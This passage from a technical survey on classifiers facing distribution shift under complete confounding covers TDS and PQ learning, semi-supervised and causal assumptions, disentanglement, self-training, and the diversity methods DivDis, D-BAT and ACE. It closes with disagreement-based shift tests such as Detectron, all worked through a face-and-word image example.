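This region is slightly larger than DIS(V) because it allows for rules that make a few errors on the source. The algorithm is sound because f and the correct rule are both among the rules being compared, so any input that f gets wrong lies in the region. If at most a share ε of deployment inputs fall there, f has an error rate of at most ε. The algorithm is complete because the disagreement coefficient limits the region to a share of about ε′ × θ(ε′) of the source inputs. Choosing ε′ so that this share is at most ε/2 leaves room for sampling error. For thresholds with uniform source inputs, θ is 2, so ε′ = ε/4 is small enough.

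For the four face-and-word rules, the test counts images whose face and word conflict, and rejects if there are too many. The classifier may still be right after a rejection, since it may happen to follow the intended concept.

Klivans and colleagues also developed algorithms for specific classes, including *halfspaces*, rules that label inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. In the table, d is the number of coordinates in an input.

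| Class of rules | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin | Isotropic log-concave (a family that includes the standard Gaussian) | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces | Standard Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Standard Gaussian or uniform random bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

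These source distributions are much simpler than any collection of photographs, so the results don't directly apply to an image classifier like the one in the face-and-word example.

### Where the region test fails

For halfspaces in general, the region test can require a number of training examples that grows exponentially with d, for the same reason as in the single-point example. Consider halfspaces that output 1 only beyond a boundary at distance √d from the origin, each in a different direction. Almost no Gaussian inputs lie beyond any one of these boundaries, and two such halfspaces in opposite directions differ on at most 2e^(−d/2) of the inputs, which is less than one in 10²¹ when d = 100. But nearly half of all Gaussian inputs are at least √d from the origin, and each of those lies beyond some boundary in this family. The region therefore contains a large share of the inputs even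 after training has reduced the error to almost nothing.

Klivans and colleagues solve this by treating very unbalanced halfspaces separately. If almost all the training labels are the same, the learner compares the *moments* of the deployment inputs with those of the Gaussian (moments are averages of coordinates and of products of coordinates). If they match closely enough, very few deployment inputs can lie far out in any one direction, so the learner can safely give every input the same label. If the training data contain enough of both labels, the learner can locate the boundary accurately and use the region test.

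Their algorithms for intersections of halfspaces and for decision trees also match moments. These algorithms approximate rules by polynomials, and the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial. If the moments match up to a high enough degree, the average squared difference must be almost the same on source and deployment inputs. The test therefore limits how much two rules that fit the training data can differ on deployment inputs, even if the region where such rules can differ is large.

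For some classes, every method of this kind needs exponentially many examples. When d is large, any TDS learner for convex sets with Gaussian source inputs needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or deployment examples, even to reach an error of 10%. At d = 1,000, that is about a trillion examples. Klivans and colleagues prove the same bound for monotone functions of d bits, in which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Ordinary learning without distribution shift is much faster for both classes.

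Klivans and colleagues prove their lower bound of order λ (the smallest possible sum of a rule's source and deployment errors) with an example in which the deployment inputs have exactly the same distribution as the source inputs, but every correct label is reversed. The learner receives the same data as it would without the reversal, when completeness requires it to accept and soundness requires a classifier that fits the source labels. After the reversal, that classifier is wrong almost everywhere. Any rule's two errors add up to 1, so λ is 1, and the learner's error is nearly as high. Klivans and colleagues call this example contrived, but it shows that a test on inputs can't detect a change in what the labels mean.

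Their definition of completeness also lets the learner reject harmless shifts, since it is only required to accept when the training and deployment inputs have identical distributions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues designed learners that must accept a much wider family of deployment distributions. They also separated training from testing, so that someone with little computing power could check a classifier that another party had trained.

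*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the model to regression, where the outputs are numbers, and to some neural networks. One of its algorithms handles networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations in polynomial time, if the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a condition on their tails. This setting is closer to practice, though image classifiers usually have many layers.

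### Abstaining on single inputs

Rejecting a whole stream of images because 10% of them are ambiguous wastes the other 90%. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed *PQ learning*, named after a training distribution P and a test distribution Q. The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify, and abstains on everything else. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy

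P(x is outside S) + Q(x is in S and h(x) is wrong) ≤ ε.

The first term counts abstentions only on the source distribution. No learner could guarantee few abstentions on the deployment data, because those inputs might be entirely unlike the source data.

The Rejectron algorithm trains h on the labeled data, then searches H for a rule that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two rules differ and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds none. Suppose h classifies images by the word. The smile rule agrees with h on every training image but disagrees on every conflicting image, so Rejectron abstains on those. At r = 10%, it labels the remaining 90% correctly whichever of the four rules the labelers intended.

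Rejectron compares pairs of rules, so it also handles the single-point example well. No rule in V differs from h on more than 0.2% of the deployment inputs, so at a tolerance of 1% it doesn't need to abstain. If half the deployment inputs were copies of one unseen input, a rule marking that input would differ from h on at least half of them, and Rejectron would abstain on the copies. A learner without unlabeled deployment inputs couldn't detect these copies.

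A second version, URejectron, uses no labels. It looks for two rules that agree on training inputs but not on deployment inputs, and abstains where they differ. Since these rules don't have to fit the training labels, it may abstain more often than necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple form of it on handwritten letters, training on lower-case letters only and then testing on a mix of lower and upper case. It was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were upper-case. They warn against using PQ learning where abstentions would fall unevenly on different groups of people. For example, a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might abstain mainly on everyone else. In such cases they recommend collecting more diverse training data.

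PQ learning seems more demanding than TDS learning because it requires a decision about each input. Earlier work showed that a PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved the converse for learners that work with any source distribution. When a TDS learner rejects, it has in effect detected a difference between samples of source and deployment inputs. Their method turns this difference into a weak test that identifies which distribution a single input came from slightly better than chance. It then combines many such tests to divide the inputs into three kinds of areas. Where the TDS learner accepts, the method uses that learner's classifier. It abstains in areas that contain almost only deployment inputs. It can output any label in areas that contain almost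 only source inputs, because so few deployment inputs fall there.

Because of the equivalence, known hardness results also apply to TDS learning. Without assumptions about the source inputs, an efficient TDS learner for halfspaces would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, so the restrictions in the table above may be hard to avoid. The same work shows that efficient learning is possible if the learner can choose inputs and request their labels before it sees the deployment data.

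### When the class contains every labeling

All these methods depend on the choice of H. If H contains every possible rule from inputs to labels, then every input outside the training data is in the region of disagreement. This is because we can take any rule that fits the training labels, change its label for one such input, and get another rule in H that also fits.

The region test then measures only the share of deployment images that are not exact copies of training images. For photographs this is close to 100%, whether or not any face conflicts with its word. Looking at pairs instead doesn't help, because H also contains a rule that agrees with h on the training inputs and disagrees with it everywhere else, so Rejectron would abstain on every new image. Collecting many different rules wouldn't solve the problem either, since Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of diverse hypotheses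 can all perform at chance. Large neural networks can fit even random labels on their training images, so the set of all rules such a network could output is almost as unrestricted as this H.

People have to restrict H to learn anything about concepts, and the test's result depends on which rules they include. Suppose every smiling face in the training data also had a yellow background and every unsmiling face a blue one. In the deployment data, face and word always match, but half the images have the opposite background. If H contains only rules about the face and the word, no image falls in the region and the learner accepts. Adding rules about the background to H puts half the images in the region, so the learner rejects. If the labelers meant the background, the classifier accepted under the smaller H would be wrong on half the images.

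## Which assumptions let unlabeled inputs carry information about labels?

*The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* proves that knowing the exact distribution of the inputs doesn't reduce the number of labels a learner needs when the hypothesis class contains every possible function. When the class contains only rules that copy one of n input bits, the same knowledge reduces that number by a factor of order log n.

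Semi-supervised learning means training on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. In the standard setting, both come from the same distribution, so more labels would eventually cover every kind of input. Under complete confounding, the labels never cover the separating inputs, so an assumption that works well in the standard setting can fail.

### Labels that change only where inputs are rare

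*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) lists the usual assumptions. Under the *cluster assumption*, inputs in the same cluster have the same label. Under *low-density separation*, the boundary between two labels runs through a region where inputs are rare.

Suppose a program describes each image by two numbers, one for the curve of the mouth and one for the lettering. The source images form two clusters, smiling-HAPPY and unsmiling-SAD. Of 1,000 deployment images at r = 10%, 450 fall in each of these clusters and 50 fall in each of two new ones. Empty space separates all four clusters.

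With continuous measurements, infinitely many rules fit the training labels. One might output "happy" for a smiling face with SAD in small letters, and "sad" for the same face with SAD in large letters. The cluster assumption excludes this rule because its output changes within a cluster. Each new cluster must get a single label, which leaves the smile, word, OR and AND rules, and the assumption gives no reason to prefer any of these four.

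The assumption is still useful because it reduces infinitely many rules to four. This shrinks the region of disagreement from nearly every new photograph to the two new clusters, which contain 10% of the images. The clusters can be found without anyone first thinking of faces or words.

All four rules satisfy the assumption because both features have a gap between their values. Suppose instead that the mouths in the deployment images vary smoothly from a frown to a grin, while the word is always either HAPPY or SAD. The images then form only two clusters, one for each word. The smile, OR and AND rules all change their label partway through a cluster, so the assumption excludes them. Together with the unlabeled inputs, it leaves only the word rule, but only because the word is discrete and the mouth shape is continuous. If the labelers meant the smile, the assumption is false and the learner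 has no way to detect that.

The clusters also depend on how the program represents the images. If it uses raw pixels, photographs might cluster by background or by the person shown. Daniels and colleagues apply the idea to a network's internal representation and assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in low-density regions there.

### Is the face-and-word benchmark a clustering task?

A commenter on the HappyFaces post argued that the benchmark looks less like a problem of unfamiliar inputs than one of clustering unlabeled data. He or she sketched a simple solution:

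1. Sort the unlabeled images into four clusters.
2. Use the labeled images to find the two familiar clusters, A ("happy") and B ("sad"). Call the others C and D.
3. Build one classifier that outputs "happy" for A and C, and another that outputs "happy" for A and D.

These two classifiers are the smile rule and the word rule. The method doesn't identify which is which, but it produces the same pair either way. The commenter didn't expect the method to win a contest, because its first step ignores what the labels show about the shape of two of the clusters. They suggested an algorithm that uses both labeled and unlabeled data.

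The objection is right about clean data. Once the four clusters are known, building the candidates only requires listing the four ways to label C and D. But the commenter's method omits the two that give the OR and AND rules.

Finding the four clusters is the harder part. Someone has to choose to look for four, and has to choose a representation in which face and word produce the largest gaps. The new clusters may also be small compared with variation unrelated to either feature.

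### Mixtures whose components have no names

Statisticians have a more exact version of the cluster idea. Suppose the inputs come from a *mixture*

p(x) = η p₁(x) + (1 − η) p₂(x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of inputs in the two classes, and η is the share of the first class. The mixture is *identifiable* if p(x) determines the two components and their shares. Unlimited unlabeled inputs then reveal both components. They can't reveal which component is "happy", because exchanging the names of the classes doesn't change p(x).

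*On the exponential value of labeled samples* (Castelli and Cover, 1995) studied what labels add when the learner already knows the mixture distribution of the inputs. According to *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018), this setting has two classes and each mixture component is exactly one class, so the learner needs labels only to decide which component is which class. In Castelli and Cover's 1996 follow-up, the learner knows the two component distributions but not their proportions or which class each belongs to.

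Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, give the error rate for this second case. With l labeled and u unlabeled examples, the classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error by

O(1/u) + exp(−D·l + o(l)), where D = −log(2√(η(1 − η)) ∫√(p₁(x) p₂(x)) dx).

The result holds when u grows somewhat faster than l³. The first term comes from error in estimating the shares, and the second from the risk of giving the components the wrong names. D is larger when the components overlap less. For two equally common Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centers 4 apart, D is 2. Ignoring lower-order terms, five labels reduce the second term to e^(−10), which is less than 1 in 20,000. If the components don't overlap at all, a single label is enough to name both.

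An unlabeled example is much less useful than a labeled one. Sinha and Belkin also restate a result by Ratsaby and Venkatesh for Gaussians whose centers the learner must estimate. With u unlabeled and l labeled examples in a fixed number of dimensions d, the excess error is of order d/u^(1/3) + e^(−l), so halving the first term takes eight times as many unlabeled examples.

These rates depend on the assumed model being correct. Sinha and Belkin consider true distributions that differ from the assumed ones by a small amount ε₂. The error then falls exponentially with the number of labels, l, only until it is within about ε₂ of the optimum. After that it falls in proportion to 1/√l, and extra unlabeled inputs don't restore the exponential rate.

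Complete confounding violates two of the conditions:

- **Where the labels come from.** The theorem assumes that people label random inputs from the same mixture that produces the unlabeled ones. In the running example, all the labels belong to the two old components, so they don't help to name the new ones.
- **One component per class.** The deployment mixture has four components but only two labels, so at least one class must consist of several components, and p(x) doesn't show which ones.

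Dan and colleagues weaken the original conditions by allowing more than two classes and components that only roughly match the classes. But they still assume as many components as classes, and their majority-vote method assigns no label to a region without labeled examples. This includes each of the two new clusters until someone labels an image from it.

### Whether inputs cause labels or labels cause inputs

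Schölkopf and colleagues offer a causal explanation for why labels would follow clusters. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause C into an effect E is independent of the distribution of the cause, so P(E | C) contains no information about P(C).

Suppose the input X causes the label Y. Their example is the prediction of how a cell will splice a gene from its DNA sequence. The splicing machinery works in much the same way whatever sequences a species happens to have. By the independence assumption, P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so more unlabeled inputs can't improve an estimate of the labeling rule. (They may still show where accuracy matters, as in the example of a line through a square.)

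Often the label causes the input. A person who intends to write a 7 moves the pen accordingly, and the result is an image of a 7. Here the independent parts are P(Y) and P(X | Y), and both of the following are built from them:

P(X) = Σ P(X | y) P(y), summed over the labels y, and P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X).

When the label causes the input, P(X) and P(Y | X) both depend on P(Y) and P(X | Y), so P(X) can contain information about P(Y | X). For example, if each digit produces images that resemble a typical shape, the inputs form clusters that match the labels. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effect *anticausal*.

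The evidence comes from a reanalysis of three earlier comparisons between methods that use unlabeled data and methods that don't. The reanalysis sorted the datasets by causal direction, and grouped the anticausal ones with those in which an input and the label share a hidden cause.

| Comparison | Inputs cause labels | Anticausal or hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 8 benchmark datasets, 11 semi-supervised methods | No significant gain on the one such dataset | Gains on most |
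| 26 datasets, self-training added to 6 classifiers | No significant gain on the three such datasets | Gains on several |
| 31 regression datasets | Usually little gain on nine datasets (p = 0.65) | Lower error on all seven (p = 0.016) |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is thin. Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective, and they left out some datasets as unclear. The first two comparisons contain only four datasets in which inputs cause labels. For the regression comparison, they sorted the datasets before analyzing them. The p-value of 0.016 is the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can give for seven datasets. With only nine regression datasets in which inputs cause labels, a high p-value doesn't show that unlabeled inputs are useless for such datasets.

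*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) repeats the claim that semi-supervised learning should be impossible when inputs cause labels. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) extend the analysis in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* to cases where some inputs are causes of the label and others are effects, such as the risk factors and symptoms of a disease. They argue that the useful information is in how the symptoms are distributed given the risk factors.

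Which case describes the face-and-word images depends on how they were made and labeled. If someone looked at finished images and labeled them, the images caused the labels, and the independence assumption implies that the images alone contain no information about that person's rule. If a designer first chose "happy" and then drew a smile and wrote HAPPY, the label caused both features. In the deployment images, however, face and word are separate choices, and each causes part of the image. Unlabeled images can at best reveal that there were two choices with two values each, which again gives four clusters. They don't show which choice the training labels recorded.

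The anticausal view does suggest one assumption that deployment inputs can refute, which is that only the class frequencies change after training, while P(X | Y) stays the same. Under this assumption, the deployment data could contain only the two old combinations in new proportions. A single smiling face with SAD refutes the assumption, because under any of the four rules, the image's class contained nothing like it in training.

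A well-known theorem on *co-training* has a similar weakness. It assumes that the input has two parts that each predict the label accurately and are independent given the label. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out that we would expect this independence if the label caused both parts. Face and word satisfy these conditions perfectly in the source data. But in the deployment data, they can't both predict the label accurately if r is large, because their error rates add up to at least r.

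### Looking for the underlying factors

Perhaps an algorithm could first discover face and word as separate factors without labels, and leave the naming for later. This is the aim of *disentanglement*, in which changing one real factor should change only one number in the learned representation.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that we can't identify the separate factors behind unlabeled inputs without further assumptions. Suppose two or more independent, continuous factors z produce the inputs x. The paper constructs infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z, yet f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z. The same inputs could therefore have come from z or from f(z). A representation that separates one set of factors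 mixes up the other, and we can't tell from the inputs which set is real.

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives new factors, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent Gaussians with the same mean and variance, but each depends on both z₁ and z₂.

The theorem doesn't cover two-valued factors such as face and word, but they have a similar problem. Half the faces in the 1,000 images smile, and the word conflicts with the face in 10% of the smiling images and 10% of the unsmiling ones, which puts 50 images in each of the new clusters. Whether the face smiles is therefore exactly independent of whether face and word conflict. Face and word are strongly dependent, because they match in 90% of the images. An algorithm that looks for independent factors would pick face and conflict over face and word, although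 people would find "conflict" an odd thing to single out.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They don't claim that disentanglement always fails in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the theorem holds even with unlimited data, but doesn't account for structure that real data may have, which could lead some methods to the right factors. To rely on such structure, developers would have to know that their method suits their data, and they can't confirm that from the inputs alone.

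### When self-training drops a spurious feature

In *self-training*, a classifier labels the unlabeled inputs itself and then trains on those labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that, in one setting, this removes the classifier's existing mistakes rather than reinforcing them.

The classifier computes a score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and outputs its sign. The signal features x₁ determine the label. The spurious features x₂ correlate with the label in the source data, but in the target data they are Gaussian noise, independent of both the label and x₁. Starting from a classifier trained on the source, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average of exp(−|score|) over the unlabeled inputs, while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. This loss is smaller when scores are farther from zero, so reducing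 it makes the classifier's predictions more confident on average.

Although the loss has no term that explicitly penalizes using x₂, w₂ shrinks because the spurious feature raises the average loss on inputs that the signal already classifies with confidence. Suppose the signal gives an input a score of 3, and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Without the spurious feature, the loss is e^(−3), about 0.050. With it, the expected loss is the average of e^(−2) and e^(−4), about 0.077, so reducing w₂ lowers the loss. If the signal's score is 0, the loss is 1 without the spurious feature and e^(−1), about 0.37, with it, so the algorithm increases w₂. Whether w₂ shrinks or grows overall depends on how many inputs the signal already classifies with confidence.

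The theorem therefore has conditions on both the data and the starting classifier:

- In the target data, x₁ comes from a mixture of well-separated components, each with a single peak that is neither too wide nor too narrow.
- The starting classifier gives substantial weight to the signal: if all its weights together have length 1, w₁ has length at least 1/2.
- The spurious features contribute little to its scores. The proof works, for instance, if the variance of w₂·x₂ is at most 0.03, or less for some mixtures.
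- The average loss on the target inputs is already small.

Under these conditions, self-training reduces the length of w₂ to at most ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The number of unlabeled inputs it needs grows as 1/ε⁴.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One task was to predict gender from photographs of celebrities. Gender and hair color were perfectly correlated in the source data, which is complete confounding, but not in the target data. Self-training raised target accuracy from 81% to 88%, which at first seems to contradict the two-worlds argument.

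The unlabeled data doesn't show which concept the developers wanted. Developers who wanted to predict hair color would have had equivalent data, and the same procedure would have given them a classifier that relied less on hair color. The classifier favored gender because the starting network happened to favor it.

The theorem also assumes that the signal forms separate clusters while the spurious features form a single cloud. Unlabeled inputs can show this difference, and a boundary based on the signal can pass through a low-density region. In the running example, face and word each have two distinct values, so neither has this advantage over the other. If their measurements are distributed in the same way, swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. So if self-training makes a classifier that leans toward the face use only the face, it must also make one that leans toward the word use only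 the word.

A second experiment used colored handwritten digits, with the digit as the signal. When color matched the digit in 95% of the source images, self-training raised accuracy on the target from 82% to 91%. When it matched in 97%, the network relied more on color, and self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%. Chen and colleagues could see the difference because they had labels for the target images. A developer without those labels would see only the classifier's confidence, which self-training optimizes and which can rise in both cases.

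## How do algorithms look for concepts that come apart on deployment data?

Self-training starts with one classifier and tends to reinforce the feature it already relies on. Another family of algorithms trains several classifiers on the same source labels and rewards them for giving different outputs on deployment inputs. If this works on the face-and-word images, one classifier learns to use the face and another the word, even without a list of features. The classifiers act as a small sample from the version space, which for a neural network is far too large to list.

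Benoit and colleagues write the general objective for K classifiers h₁, …, h_K as the sum

Σᵢ L_S(hᵢ) + α / (K(K − 1)) × Σ A(hᵢ, hⱼ), where the second sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j.

L_S is the ordinary training loss on the source labels. A penalizes similar outputs on the unlabeled deployment inputs, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The methods differ mainly in how they define A.

### DivDis and D-BAT

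DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains one network with several *heads*, which are separate output layers on top of shared ones. For two heads, its main penalty is the mutual information between their outputs:

MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], summed over all pairs of labels a and b.

Here p(a, b) is the share of deployment inputs that the first head labels a and the second labels b. In training, the algorithm estimates this share from predicted probabilities. Mutual information measures how well one output predicts the other, and it is zero if the two are statistically independent.

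Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information between the heads instead of simply counting the inputs on which they agree, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on all the deployment data but use the same features. Each one's output determines the other's, so their mutual information is as high as if they always agreed.

An optional second penalty compares each head's label frequencies on deployment data with the frequencies the developer expects. This stops a head from giving every deployment image the same label. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, since the network must process both a source batch and a deployment batch.

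D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, does penalize agreement directly. For two labels, 0 and 1, its penalty is

A(h₁, h₂) = average of −log [P₁(0) P₂(1) + P₁(1) P₂(0)],

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to each label. The expression in brackets is the probability that they output different labels. If both give "happy" a probability of 0.9, this is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second classifier lowers its probability to 0.1, the chance of disagreement rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

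D-BAT trains the classifiers one after another. The first learns from the source labels alone. The algorithm then holds it fixed and trains the second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first. Fitting the source labels keeps the second from becoming the first one's opposite, at least if the penalty for agreement isn't weighted too heavily.

This order works best when the first network follows a single concept. Daniels and colleagues argue that if face and word are equally easy to learn, an ordinary network puts its boundary midway between the two source clusters, where it can pass through both kinds of conflicting images. Its outputs on those images then mix the two features, and a second network that contradicts it doesn't follow either feature cleanly.

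An experiment on the original Waterbirds images, where the source data include some exceptions, fits this explanation. When both networks were given bird labels, D-BAT averaged 60.2% accuracy at classifying birds, and results varied widely between runs. When Daniels and colleagues gave one of the networks background labels instead, bird accuracy rose to 89.6%. But to do this, a developer must already know the second concept and have labels for it.

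### One ACE update on the face-and-word images

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, trains its heads together but encourages disagreement on only some of the deployment inputs. The developer sets a lower bound r̄ on the disagreement rate. Two heads can disagree in two ways. The first can predict "happy" and the second "sad", or the reverse. By default, ACE assigns half of r̄ to each of these cases.

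Suppose r̄ is 0.1 and a batch contains 20 deployment images, including one of each conflicting kind. (Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 for their image datasets.) ACE then chooses 20 × 0.05 = 1 image for each kind of disagreement. Early in training, both heads might rely mainly on the word, with the first slightly more sensitive to the face:

| Images in the batch | Head 1: P("happy") | Head 2: P("happy") | P(head 1 "happy", head 2 "sad") | P(head 1 "sad", head 2 "happy") |
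|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 smiling, HAPPY | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 9 unsmiling, SAD | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 1 smiling, SAD | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.315 | 0.165 |
| 1 unsmiling, HAPPY | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.165 | 0.315 |

At this point the two heads still give every image the same label, since their probabilities are always on the same side of 0.5. The update uses the small differences between them:

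1. ACE finds the image with the highest value in each of the last two columns. These are the smiling face with SAD and the unsmiling face with HAPPY.
2. It gives each chosen image a temporary label for each head. For the smiling face with SAD, these are "happy" for head 1 and "sad" for head 2. For the other image, they are the reverse.
3. It computes the loss on these labels. For each image, this is −log 0.45 − log 0.70, or about 1.16.
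4. It adds the loss on a batch of labeled source images and adjusts the network to reduce the total. The other 18 deployment images have no effect on this update.

In general, with k images for each kind of disagreement, the loss on the deployment inputs is

L_T = (1/k) Σ [−log P₁("happy") − log P₂("sad")] + (1/k) Σ [−log P₁("sad") − log P₂("happy")],

where each sum covers the k images most likely to show that disagreement.

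After the update, head 1 is more likely to output "happy" for a smiling face with SAD, and head 2 is less likely to. ACE then selects again for the next batch. As this continues, head 1 moves toward the smile rule and head 2 toward the word rule. If head 2 had been more sensitive to the face, the heads would have swapped roles.

ACE amplifies existing differences between the heads, which come from their random starting values. In practice, it raises its bound from zero to r̄ in equal steps. A variant pools the two kinds of disagreement and selects the most likely cases overall, which suits data where one kind is much rarer than the other. In a study of measurement tampering, where disagreement could go only one way, Daniels and colleagues dropped the other kind.

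### Which pairs the objectives prefer

Smile and word are only two of the four candidates, so the algorithms could also return OR and AND. Suppose the four combinations of face and word are equally common in the deployment data. The table shows how pairs of rules compare on the quantities that D-BAT and DivDis use:

| Pair of rules | Share of images on which they differ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
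| Smile and word | 50% | 0 bits |
| OR and AND | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| Smile or word, with OR or AND | 25% | 0.31 bits |
| Smile and smile | 0% | 1 bit |

D-BAT's penalty does not distinguish the smile and word pair from the OR and AND pair, because both pairs differ on exactly the conflicting images. DivDis favors smile and word here, because only their outputs are independent. ACE with separate groups also excludes OR and AND, because the OR rule never outputs "sad" where the AND rule outputs "happy". The pooled variant of ACE accepts any pair that differs on a large enough share of images, including OR and AND.

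These preferences depend on the disagreement rate. Daniels and colleagues show that the DivDis penalty is as low as possible for the correct pair only at one particular rate, which is 0.5 for balanced labels. The D-BAT penalty is as low as possible for that pair only at a rate of 1, and the ACE penalty is whenever its lower bounds hold. But other pairs may reach the same minimum. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training on the source labels also gives the correct pair the lowest possible loss, since every candidate fits those labels, yet it doesn't find the concepts.

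### Testing a classifier that is already in use

A developer may only want to know whether an existing classifier has become unreliable on deployment data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test for this called the Detectron. It turns the Rejectron algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues into a practical method for neural networks and decision trees.

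The test looks for *constrained disagreement classifiers*. Each is of the same type as the existing classifier f and performs about as well on the training distribution, but contradicts f on as many deployment inputs as possible. For N possible labels, the loss on a deployment input x is

−1/(N − 1) × Σ log P(c), summed over every label c except f(x),

where P(c) is the new classifier's probability for label c. With two labels, this is the ordinary loss with f's label reversed. With more, it spreads the new classifier's probability over all the labels that f did not choose.

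Ginsberg and colleagues multiply the disagreement loss by 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of deployment inputs, to keep training accuracy the first priority. They calculate that disagreeing on all m inputs then counts for m/(m + 1), slightly less than getting one more training example right.

The full test works as follows:

1. Train a constrained disagreement classifier on the m deployment inputs. Remove the inputs on which it contradicts f, and train another on the rest, up to a total of five.
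2. Record the share of the m inputs on which at least one of them contradicts f.
3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with m held-out inputs from the training distribution in place of the deployment inputs.
4. Report a harmful shift if the share for the deployment inputs is higher than in 95% of these repetitions.

The comparison is necessary because the algorithm measures disagreement on the same inputs it trained on, so some disagreement will appear even without a shift. For fresh inputs, Ginsberg and colleagues also prove that if nothing has shifted, the probability that a new classifier contradicts f more often on n deployment inputs than on n training-type inputs is at most ½(1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. This is about 41% for n = 10. A higher probability would prove a shift, but using fresh inputs means splitting an already small sample.

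They evaluated the test on 100 random samples of each size from three datasets where classifiers lose accuracy: CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected set of small photographs; Camelyon17, tissue slides from different hospitals; and heart disease records from several countries. A second version of the test compares the entropy of the classifiers' average predictions instead of counting contradictions. The table gives the detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 deployment inputs, at a false alarm rate of 5%:

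| Dataset | Disagreement version | Entropy version | Best of seven other methods at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 37%, 54%, 83% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 33%, 52%, 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 97%, 100%, 96% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 42%, 62%, 89% |
| Heart disease | 24%, 57%, 82% | 45%, 88%, 100% | 15%, 51%, 98% |

The advantage is largest for tissue slides, where ten unlabeled inputs are nearly always enough to detect the shift. On the re-collected photographs, a test on ten inputs fails to detect the shift in most samples, and the gain over a plain ensemble is small. The last column shows the best result from any competing method on each dataset. This is a stricter comparison than using any single competitor, because none of them was the strongest on all three datasets.

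If the existing classifier uses the word, a new one can disagree with it on conflicting images by using the face, as in Rejectron. The new classifier can't do this on held-out source images, where the word and face agree, so the test can detect the difference. But the test would detect the same difference if the labelers had meant the word and the existing classifier were making no errors.

The test also depends on limited training. If training goes on too long, the new classifiers learn to contradict f on nearly every input in both samples, and the difference disappears. This is the same problem as having a hypothesis class that contains every labeling. In experiments with 100 images, the difference was largest after about 50 training batches. To avoid training too long, Ginsberg and colleagues stop once accuracy on held-out training data falls by more than 5%. The test can also miss a harmful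 shift if the chosen type of classifier is too limited to express the alternative concept.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar search to bound a classifier's error. They define the *disagreement discrepancy* between a classifier h and another classifier h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = P_T(h ≠ h′) − P_S(h ≠ h′),

the share of deployment inputs on which they differ minus the share of source inputs. If y* is the correct labeling, Δ(h, y*) is the increase in h's error from source to deployment. Nobody can measure this without deployment labels. Rosenfeld and Garg instead train a *critic*, a classifier h′ that makes Δ(h, h′) as large as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labeling, then

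err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + Δ(h, h′),

plus a margin for sampling error.

For a classifier that follows the word, the smile rule would be such a critic, and the bound would be r, as in the two-candidate analysis. This discrepancy keeps h fixed, as does the localized discrepancy of Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

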